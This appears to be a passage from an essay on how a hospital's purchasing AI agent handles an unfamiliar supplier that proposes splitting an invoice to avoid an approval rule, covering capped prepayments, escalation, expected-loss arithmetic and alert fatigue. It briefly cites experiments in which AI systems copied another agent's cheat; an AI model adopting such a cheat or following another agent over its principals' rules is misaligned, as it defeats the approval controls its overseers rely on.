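**The agent should limit the possible loss in case the partner is the worst type.** It could offer to pay $2,000 in advance and the rest on delivery. This caps the hospital's financial loss at $2,000 whatever the supplier intends, which applies the idea of a security value to a single order. The agent also has to plan for a shortage, perhaps by reserving a few cases elsewhere, since a missed delivery could harm patients even if the hospital recovered its money. It should also withhold any information the supplier does not need, such as patients' names.

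The agent should send the manager and a deputy the price, the deadline and the single invoice that needs a decision, and tell them that the supplier proposed splitting it. It should not place an order until one of them replies. The agent should also warn any other purchasing agents at the hospital about the proposal it refused, because warnings greatly reduced copied cheating in Vaid's experiments when the system had not already accepted the cheat.

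The order of these steps matters most when the deal is attractive. An agent that starts by verifying the supplier may find that the company is real, the stock exists and the price is fair, and then treat the two invoices as a formality.

### What caution costs

If the agent refuses to split the order, the hospital loses the $420 discount unless the supplier offers it on a single invoice. The hospital may also lose the goods because of the delay. It should accept these losses because the approval rule is a condition of the agent's job. For the checks, however, the hospital can weigh the cost of each against the loss it might prevent.

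Suppose 2 per cent of suppliers would keep a prepayment without delivering. The expected loss on a $14,000 prepaid order is $280, which is the most that even a perfect check would be worth. If the hospital pays only $2,000 in advance, the expected loss falls to $40. Financially, a background check that costs $100 of staff time is worth making for the first order but not the second. An agent that limits what a stranger can take can often safely trust the stranger more.

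There is also a case for trusting unfamiliar agents that are open about what they are. Tenner wrote that it declared itself an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but websites blocked it just as they would have blocked a bot that didn't. Refusing honest and secretive agents alike gives the honest ones a reason to become secretive. The hospital could instead let any agent that identifies its company make small offers, with payment on delivery. Newcomers could then build a record at little risk to the hospital.

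More suspicion also leads to more false accusations. Suppose the hospital's agent receives 1,000 offers a year, 20 of them dishonest, and reports 90 per cent of the dishonest suppliers and 5 per cent of the honest ones as likely frauds. The manager gets 67 reports, of which 49 accuse an honest supplier. Sharing these reports with other buyers could damage the honest suppliers' reputations. The agent can avoid much of this harm by reporting conduct instead of motives. For example, "The supplier proposed two invoices for one requirement" is accurate whether the supplier's agent was dishonest or didn't know the rule.

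After a few dozen false alarms, the manager may stop reading the reports. OpenAI's 2025 rules describe a similar danger, that users who must confirm trivial actions may get used to approving everything. The hospital's agent should therefore handle routine purchases without asking, collect minor concerns in a weekly summary, and send an immediate message only when someone has to decide. An order that needs approval should wait until someone answers. If nobody reads the message, the hospital may run short of infusion sets, so the agent also needs someone it can reach by telephone at the weekend.
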